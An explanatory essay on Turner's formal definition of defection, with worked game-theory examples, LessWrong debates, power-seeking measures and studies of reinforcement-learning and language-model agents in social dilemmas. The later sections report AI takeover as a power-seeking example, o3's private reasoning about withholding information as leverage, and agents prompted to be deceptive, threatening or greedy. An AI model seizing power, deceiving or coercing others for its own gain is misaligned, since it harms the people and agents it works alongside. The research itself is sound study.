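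The same holds in many other games. When each player can gain by leaving mutual cooperation at a cost to the other, a weighting can keep both departures from counting as defection only if the product of the two gains is at least as large as the product of the two losses. In the RAND game, the product of the gains was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and that of the losses was 2 × 1.5 = 3. Rescaling either player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same factor, so this test doesn't require comparing payoffs between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same comparison to distinguish pure Prisoner's Dilemmas, where the product of the gains is no larger than that of the losses, from impure ones. When the product of the gains is strictly smaller, any weighting that isn't zero for both players makes at least one departure a defection, though which player's departure counts depends on the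 weights.

Constant-sum games are the borderline case, and they pose a problem for one of Turner's examples. Turner wrote in a later comment that if two people each do half the work on a project, an implicit social contract can make it defection for one to take all the credit. Without such a contract, the two are playing a constant-sum game, and taking the credit is merely rational. Turner presents this as a difference in weights.

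Weights can't do that if credit is the payoff, an objection Turner does not consider in his comment. Suppose there are 100 points of credit and the baseline is 50 each. In a constant-sum game, only the player with the smaller weight can defect, so player 1 defects by taking everything only if α₁ < α₂, and player 2 only if α₂ < α₁. No weighting satisfies both conditions, but a contract to share credit is supposed to bind both partners.

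The example works if the payoffs aren't simply points of credit. Suppose the first half of the credit is worth 10 to each partner and the second half only 6. If either partner takes all the credit, they gain 6 and the other loses 10, which is defection under equal weighting. Resentment or a ruined partnership could have the same effect. But then the game is no longer constant-sum, and the payoffs determine whether taking the credit is defection. The contract doesn't affect the result unless breaking it causes the resentment.

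### Disagreement about the baseline

Turner made the remark about credit in December 2020, in the comments on another LessWrong post about the Stag Hunt, while explaining why people disagree about who has defected. They can disagree about what everybody was going to do as well as about the weights. For example, one hunter thinks the whole group has agreed to hunt stag, but another doubts it and hunts rabbit. The first calls this defection, and the second replies that the stag hunt was unlikely to succeed and that at least somebody brought home a rabbit.

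Turner explains well how such arguments start, but his definition supports each hunter somewhat less than he suggests. If everyone was going to hunt stag, the baseline was a Nash equilibrium, and nobody can formally defect from one. Turner more or less concedes this by calling the rabbit hunter's choice "worse than a defection", because it hurt the group without benefiting the hunter. The doubter's excuse can also fail, because between the two bounds worked out for the Stag Hunt, leaving is a defection even when the doubt is justified.

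The example also uses a second idea of what a baseline is. The original definition is based on what one player gains by changing strategy while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In the December comment, the first hunter's baseline is the profile "you thought we'd agreed to follow". The two baselines are the same as long as people keep their agreements, but they differ if Carla agrees to hunt stag and then stays at home. A companion who goes after rabbits has then broken the agreement, even though the agreed hunt was not going to happen. A modeller has to choose whether the baseline represents what the players agreed to do or what they were actually going to do.

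People can also disagree about the payoffs, a possibility Turner's account leaves out. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that calling it "defecting" when someone backs out of a Stag Hunt implies that the person deserves punishment. The commenter didn't want a drunk friend with a crazy plan to feel entitled to punish the sober friends who think it's stupid. The sober friends may know exactly what everyone else will do and care about everyone equally, but they don't believe there is a stag.

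### When defecting seems right

Rob Bensinger, another participant in the December discussion, objected to treating defection as antisocial at all. He argued that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection can be prosocial and cooperation can be destructive. If the word "Defect" suggests otherwise, he said, people should change the label instead of switching to a different game.

The discussion drew on a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). Yudkowsky thought the usual prison story misleads because most people care somewhat about their accomplice. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humanity can obtain by working with a "paperclip maximizer", an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Each side can seize extra substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. The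 two will never meet again.

| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky expects readers to feel that humanity should defect even if the maximizer cooperates, because cooperating would sacrifice a billion lives for two paperclips. He doesn't think this removes the dilemma, since both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

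Under Turner's definition, whether humanity's move is a defection depends on the weights. Leaving mutual cooperation gains a billion lives and costs two paperclips. If a billion lives count for more than two paperclips, the move raises the weighted total and isn't a defection. The maximizer's corresponding move gains one paperclip and costs two billion lives, so under the same weights it is a defection. If a billion lives count the same as one paperclip, both moves are defections. Many people would still say that humanity should make its move, which fits Bensinger's point that calling an act a formal defection doesn't show that it is wrong. Consistent with this, Turner insists that the definition is descriptive. Turner also speculated that people feel bad about defecting when it breaks an implicit contract, and may never feel bad when they see no contract.

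### Two rival definitions

jimmy preferred a test that requires no weights. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. jimmy distinguished two ways of falling below it. A "negligently sub-Pareto" move, made without enough care to stay on the frontier, is the kind of defection that deserves retaliation. A "deliberately sub-Pareto move" is the retaliation itself. Somebody who stays on the frontier may be driving a hard bargain, but is at least bargaining.

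This suits AA, because the arrangement that gives each player 60 cents is on the frontier: JW can't get more unless AA gets less. The actual result of 40 and 65 cents is well below the frontier, since constant cooperation would have paid 50 and 100. So jimmy can say that AA's demand was legitimate and the waste came from the fighting. The bargain AA wanted would have cost the pair 30 cents out of a possible 150, and the fighting cost them 45.

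Turner pointed out that the sub-Pareto test does badly in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because three of the four outcomes are usually on the Pareto frontier. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who betrays a cooperator moves the outcome from (3, 3) to (4, 0). The victim can then gain only if the betrayer gets less than 4, so the betrayal is not sub-Pareto. If the victim also stops cooperating, the outcome is (1, 1), which is below the frontier. jimmy could call the victim's move retaliation, but the test doesn't count the original betrayal as an offence. Turner had no interest in a definition that doesn't count defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma as defection. jimmy replied that the traditional label brings in ideas of duty and desertion that the game may not justify.

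A different commenter proposed that defection occurs when a person or sub-coalition "benefits from violating their expected coalition strategy". This covers the shared-credit case, since either partner breaks the agreement by taking all the credit. Turner tested the definition on a negotiation over resources in which the expected strategy is "no one gets any", and asked whether proposing an even split, which is better for everybody, would be defection. The commenter said it would be if the agreement was that nobody should get any, but added that a coalition could make an exception for Pareto improvements. This answer overlooks the difference between proposing a split and taking a share, since an agreement not to take anything needn't forbid proposals.

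Only Turner's result about Nash equilibria follows from this simpler definition, and only for people acting alone, although the commenter also believed that all his theorems would. Two prisoners who are both expected to confess, for example, both benefit from violating that expectation if they stay silent together. Defection also becomes possible in common-payoff games, because when a group expects to do something foolish, a member who does something better benefits from violating the expected strategy. It becomes possible in constant-sum games with equal weights too, and Pareto improvements can count as defections.

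After a third participant suggested avoiding "cooperate" and "defect" as technical terms, the commenter proposed separating whether members follow or violate the consensus from whether they benefit or hurt the coalition. This is probably the most useful suggestion in the thread. Taking an even share violates the consensus but benefits the coalition if the agreement was for nobody to have any. Turner's definition concerns only benefit and harm.

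Turner asked how the proposal differed from the core, a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together. In the simplest version, each coalition S has a value v(S), the amount it can secure on its own and divide among its members. A division of the whole group's value is in the core if every coalition S receives at least v(S), so that no set of members could do better by leaving. Suppose three people can earn 12 together, any two can earn 8, and one alone earns nothing. Then an equal split of 4 each is in the core. If any two can earn 9 instead, the core is empty. Each of the three pairs would need at least 9, or 27 in total, but the pairs' shares add up to only 24 because each person belongs to two pairs.

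The commenter, who had only just come across the idea, correctly answered that the core concerns allocations, whereas defection is a change of strategy. But the commenter was wrong to think that the core covers only coalitions that split up, and not a member who leaves one coalition for another. The usual definition starts with all players in one coalition and checks every possible subset of them, which includes any new partnership.

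Turner's definition considers harm to the group, which the core does not, but it doesn't cover people who leave together. In the second version of the example, two people who start with 4 each can leave and share 9. They gain 1 between them, the third person loses 4, and the total drops from 12 to 9. This looks like defection by a pair, but the definition doesn't cover it because neither could have done it alone. A natural extension would require that every member of the departing group gain and that the weighted total fall. Under equal weights, the pair would then be defecting if both gained, while the two prisoners who stay silent together would not be.

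## Defection, power-seeking and the behaviour of AI agents

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess old posts, and Turner reviewed his own for the 2020 round. He found it "charmingly straightforward and self-contained" and would have given it a 4, or perhaps a 3 if the voting system had allowed it. He also recalled being quite confused about how defection differs from power-seeking. He thought the popular examples might have caused this confusion, since an AI that takes over the world both gains power and defects against the coalition of humans and AI.

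The post says that the definition cleared up this confusion but doesn't explain how. Working out the difference requires a definition of power for multiplayer games. Turner (TurnTrout) and Jacob Stavrianos (midco) published one eight months later.

### Power without defection, and defection without power

A player's power, in this sense, is the best expected payoff the player could reach, averaged over the goals the player might have, while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. If g stands for a goal and Pᵢᵍ for player i's payoff under that goal, then

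Powerᵢ(**s**) = average over g of [maxₐ Pᵢᵍ(a, s₋ᵢ)].

Turner first tried to define power as the ability to enforce one's will against the other players' best efforts. He settled on a definition that takes the other players' strategies as given, as his definition of defection does.

In the pasture game, suppose Ben keeps his herd as it is and Ann's only goal is the payoff in the table. Her best payoff is 6, from adding a cow, so her power is 6 whether or not she adds it. Adding the cow is a formal defection that gains her no power. The same holds for every defection in a one-shot game, because power is already calculated from the player's best action. Adding the cow does reduce Ben's power, because he can get 6 by adding a goat if Ann keeps her herd as it is, but at most 1 if she adds a cow.

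To gain power, Ann has to improve her position in a later game. Suppose she can only produce milk and spends an idle winter learning to make cheese. Next year she is equally likely to want milk, cheese or wool, and gets 6 if she can make what she wants and 0 if she can't. Learning to make cheese raises her power in next year's game from 2 to 4. Ben loses nothing, so this is a Pareto improvement and can't be a defection.

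Power can also come at somebody else's expense without any defection. Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' powers add up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, when both coins show heads, Player 1 has a payoff of 1, and Player 2 could get 1 by turning their coin over. Their powers add up to 2, although the payoffs always add up to 0. If both players randomize evenly, neither can expect more than 0, so their powers add up to 0. One commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it odd that total power increases as everybody plays worse. Turner replied that naive intuitions about power are wrong here, because better play leaves fewer mistakes to exploit.

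Stavrianos hoped to extend the result into a general principle of "power-scarcity", on which capable agents with conflicting goals end up competing for power. But he could prove it only for constant-sum games, and nobody can defect in those games under equal weighting. An AI system that took resources from people would not be defecting if the resources were worth exactly as much to it as to the people who lost them. Preventing takeovers therefore requires more than a test for defection.

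### Misalignment

Defection is an action, whereas misalignment is a conflict between what agents want. When the players' payoffs are weighted equally, partners in a Stag Hunt can defect, but opponents in matching pennies can't.

In June 2021, Turner asked LessWrong how to measure the alignment between two players in a game. He wanted constant-sum games to score lowest and common-payoff games highest. He also wanted the score to stay the same after rescaling one player's payoffs, a property that social loss lacks.

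Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered with a formula for how well player B's strategy serves player A, given what A is doing:

(A's expected payoff − the worst B could have given A) / (the best B could have given A − the worst B could have given A).

The score runs from 0 to 1. In Turner's first Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), suppose A plays C. B can give A 3 by playing C or 0 by playing D. Playing D therefore scores (0 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0, and playing C scores 1. Moving from C to D is also a defection under the formal definition, so the score and the definition agree.

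They disagree in other cases:

| B's move | Kosoy's score | Formal defection? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves mutual cooperation, T = 8 | 1 to 0 | no, the total rises |
| Stays at mutual D | 0 | no, nobody departs from anything |
| Ben adds a goat while Ann keeps | 1 to 0 | no, a pure transfer |

In any Prisoner's Dilemma, B's score is simply the probability that B plays C, whatever A does. Kosoy's measure thus reproduces the traditional labels.

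The formula doesn't include B's own payoffs. Turner liked this. He came to see that a selfless player could be perfectly aligned with an opponent even in a zero-sum game, and he declared the problem solved.

Another LessWrong user, gjm, thought Kosoy had correctly answered a different question. The formula scores how favourable an outcome is, whereas alignment is a property of agents and incentives. When people ask whether a superintelligent AI is aligned with them, they want to know whether it would tend to act in ways that suit them in a wide range of situations. One could treat the AI's whole existence as a single game and its program as the strategy, but a high score would then mean only that its behaviour is expected to be good for people, which everyone already wanted.

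gjm suggested looking at the score B gets when B plays whatever is best for B. That gives 0 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games, as Turner had asked. It also gives 0 in every Prisoner's Dilemma, since D is always best for B. The suggestion therefore can't distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma from total conflict, even though the two prisoners would both like to escape from mutual D.

### Sorting learned policies

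Turner proposed using the definition to decide whether an AI agent had learned a "non-cooperative" policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes). His example was *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind study in which pairs of agents learned by trial and error in two simple video games.

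In Gathering, each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival gives no direct reward, but it leaves the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each gets a larger reward for a capture if both are nearby.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired, and selfish hunting by how often a wolf made a capture alone. To build payoff tables, they sorted the policies by where the agents had trained. In Gathering, "cooperative" policies came from worlds with plentiful apples or short removals, and "defecting" ones from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from worlds with a large capture radius and group bonus. They then played sampled policies against each other and averaged the rewards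 to estimate R, P, S and T. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three classic games.

Turner objected to calling agents defectors just because they zap each other. He called the metric qualitative, which isn't quite accurate because a rate of zapping is a number, but choosing to count zaps was a judgement. He suggested choosing a desired strategy profile without zapping and estimating which departures from it meet his formal definition of defection.

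This would take

- a baseline policy for every agent
- rewards that one can compare across agents (Turner suggested making sure that the reward functions are identical)
- estimates of everybody's rewards after one agent switches policy and the others keep theirs.

Suppose two peaceful agents collect 40 apples each. One of them gets a policy that fires the beam, and the result is 55 apples for the shooter and 10 for the other. The total has fallen from 80 to 65, so the switch is a defection. But if apples are so scarce that a single agent can pick every one that grows, the same switch might turn 10 each into 19 and 1. The total is still 20, and the shooter hasn't defected. (These numbers are invented.)

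An agent's fixed policy includes how it reacts to others, as in Nash's reading of the RAND experiment, so an agent that looks peaceful may shoot back when shot at, leaving the shooter with no gain.

The payoff tables of Leibo and colleagues already contain much of the information the test needs. They count a table as a social dilemma only if, among other things, 2R > T + S and either T > R or P > S. Whenever T > R, a player who leaves mutual cooperation gains while the total payoff falls, so under equal weighting the "defecting" policy does defect from mutual cooperation. They also found tables in which neither T > R nor P > S held. In those, switching to the "defecting" policy never raises a player's own payoff, so the label is wrong by Turner's standard. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still describes the same procedure of classifying policies as C or D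 before evaluating their payoffs.

Turner later added a note to the post on power, saying it is a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. Reward shapes what an agent learns to do, but the agent does not necessarily want the reward. If that is right, a personal gain measured in apples shows that the policy earned more, but not that the agent was trying to get apples.

A stricter way of checking the labels appears in Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They don't cite Turner, but two of their three conditions closely resemble his. The total reward must be higher whenever an agent cooperates, whatever the others do, and for each agent there must be some situation in which defecting pays better. Together, these guarantee a baseline from which switching to the defecting policy is a formal defection under equal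 weighting. (Their third condition is that everybody prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.)

Willis and colleagues tested three games by varying the number of cooperators and averaging rewards over 225 episodes. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that never recover once somebody takes the last apple. Agents always got more reward by defecting, and each additional defector lowered the total reward, so every switch from cooperation counted as defection under the formal definition. Clean Up, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, also met the conditions. Externality Mushrooms did not, although its designers had meant it to tempt agents into eating mushrooms that benefit only the eater. The total reward was highest with one "defector" among the five agents, and agents generally did better by cooperating. This hadn't been apparent from the rules,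 which is a good reason to measure rewards before labelling behaviour as defection.

Their main measure also comes closer to what gjm wanted, because it concerns incentives. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. It is 3/4 in Turner's first Prisoner's Dilemma. A player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting, so defecting pays more only when s is above 3/4. The threshold is the same against a defector. Willis and colleagues estimated the level at 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent gives its own apples about two and a half times as much weight as any one neighbour's.

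### Language-model agents

Researchers who study language models in social dilemmas define defection in several ways, some of which would fail Turner's test. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports "hard defection" when a model's private reasoning contains language about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such language appeared in 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 and in none of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. This measures what a model was thinking about, not what anybody gained or lost. Helping didn't reduce a model's own payoff in that task, so withholding brings no personal gain unless it extracts something in return. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) has each agent learn to recognize defection from the predicted harm to itself. Ann would therefore count Ben's goat as a defection, and this criterion doesn't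 require the other agent to gain.

Some other work labels an agent a defector because of how it was instructed. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put four language-model agents in charge of a shared resource and prompted one of them to be greedy, deceptive, threatening, punitive, quick to grab or prone to panic buying. They describe all six behaviours as ways to maximize individual gain at collective expense, which is almost exactly Turner's informal definition. But their description of punishment includes harming others even when the punisher also loses, which doesn't meet Turner's condition that the defector gains.

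It is also doubtful whether the other behaviours count as defection. With GPT-4.1-mini, four cooperative agents collected 120 units each and the resource lasted all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average and the agents collected an average of 47.7 units each, or about 191 in total instead of 480, which is plainly a social loss. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report gains as an average over all four agents, so they don't show directly whether the uncooperative one came out ahead. But they also report a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of 0.3. Among four agents, this means that the largest share can't be more than 55%, or about 105 units, which is less than the 120 the agent could have had by cooperating. This estimate is rough because the figures are averages over many runs, but the typical uncooperative agent seems to have depleted the resource and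 ended up with less than it would have had by cooperating.

Published payoff tables make the check much easier. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play four games, telling each model to maximize its own points. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, with a bonus of 2 for whoever named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. In the Trust game, an investor decides whether to invest and a recipient decides whether to share the returns. Turner's conditions give these verdicts under equal weighting:

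| Move labelled as defection | Mover's payoff | Total | Formal defection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: leave mutual cooperation | 2 to 3 | 4 to 3 | yes |
| Public goods, three players: stop contributing when all contribute | 1.5 to 2 | 4.5 to 4 | yes |
| Traveler's Dilemma: undercut $5 with $4 | 5 to 6 | 10 to 8 | yes |
| Trust: recipient keeps the returns | 10 to 20 | 20 to 20 | no |
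| Trust: investor stops investing with such a recipient | 0 to 4 | 20 to 8 | yes |

The investor in the Trust game is in the same position as Bill with his cap.

Tewolde and colleagues found that the newer models chose the uncooperative action almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. But in all four games, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to play the uncooperative action, and a player who stays in an equilibrium does not defect under Turner's definition. The newer models count as defectors in his sense only if we judge them against a cooperative baseline that they hardly ever reached.

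The study also tested ways to make cooperation more rewarding. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without help and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to transfer payoffs to each other. These transfers don't change the total payoff, so in Turner's terms a contract works entirely by removing the personal gain from defecting.

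The closest match to Turner's two conditions comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), which builds on Bengt Holmström's economic theory of why people in teams shirk. An agent can either collect a small reward for local work or incur a cost to uncover a hidden danger that threatens another agent. Uncovering the danger is worthwhile for the group if the benefit exceeds the agent's cost, but bad for the agent if its own share of the benefit is smaller than that cost. When both are true and the baseline is to uncover the danger, switching to local work meets Turner's formal definition of defection, provided the agents' payoffs are weighted equally.

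In one version, scripted partners ensured that the team would succeed if the agent uncovered the danger and fail if it didn't. Success gave the team a total reward of 1, and local work gave the agent 0.35. In a typical case, uncovering the danger meant giving up that 0.35 and losing a further 0.10. An agent entitled to 40% of the team's reward would then gain 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 by sticking to local work, while its partner would lose at least 0.60.

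Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model while varying the cost and the agent's share. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private incentive closely. It never helped just below the point where helping benefited it, and always helped just above that point. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both had shown that they understood the payoffs perfectly, and in their stated reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the other agent's safety.

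Fable behaved differently when its partner was another model instead of a script. It chose to uncover the danger in 55.6% of cases when there was no direct charge, in 5.6% when the charge was 0.15, and never when it was 0.40. This pattern resembles defection but may not qualify, because Fable's team never succeeded at any charge in this version. If uncovering the danger wasn't helping anybody, going back to local work did not harm the group, and Turner's second condition fails.
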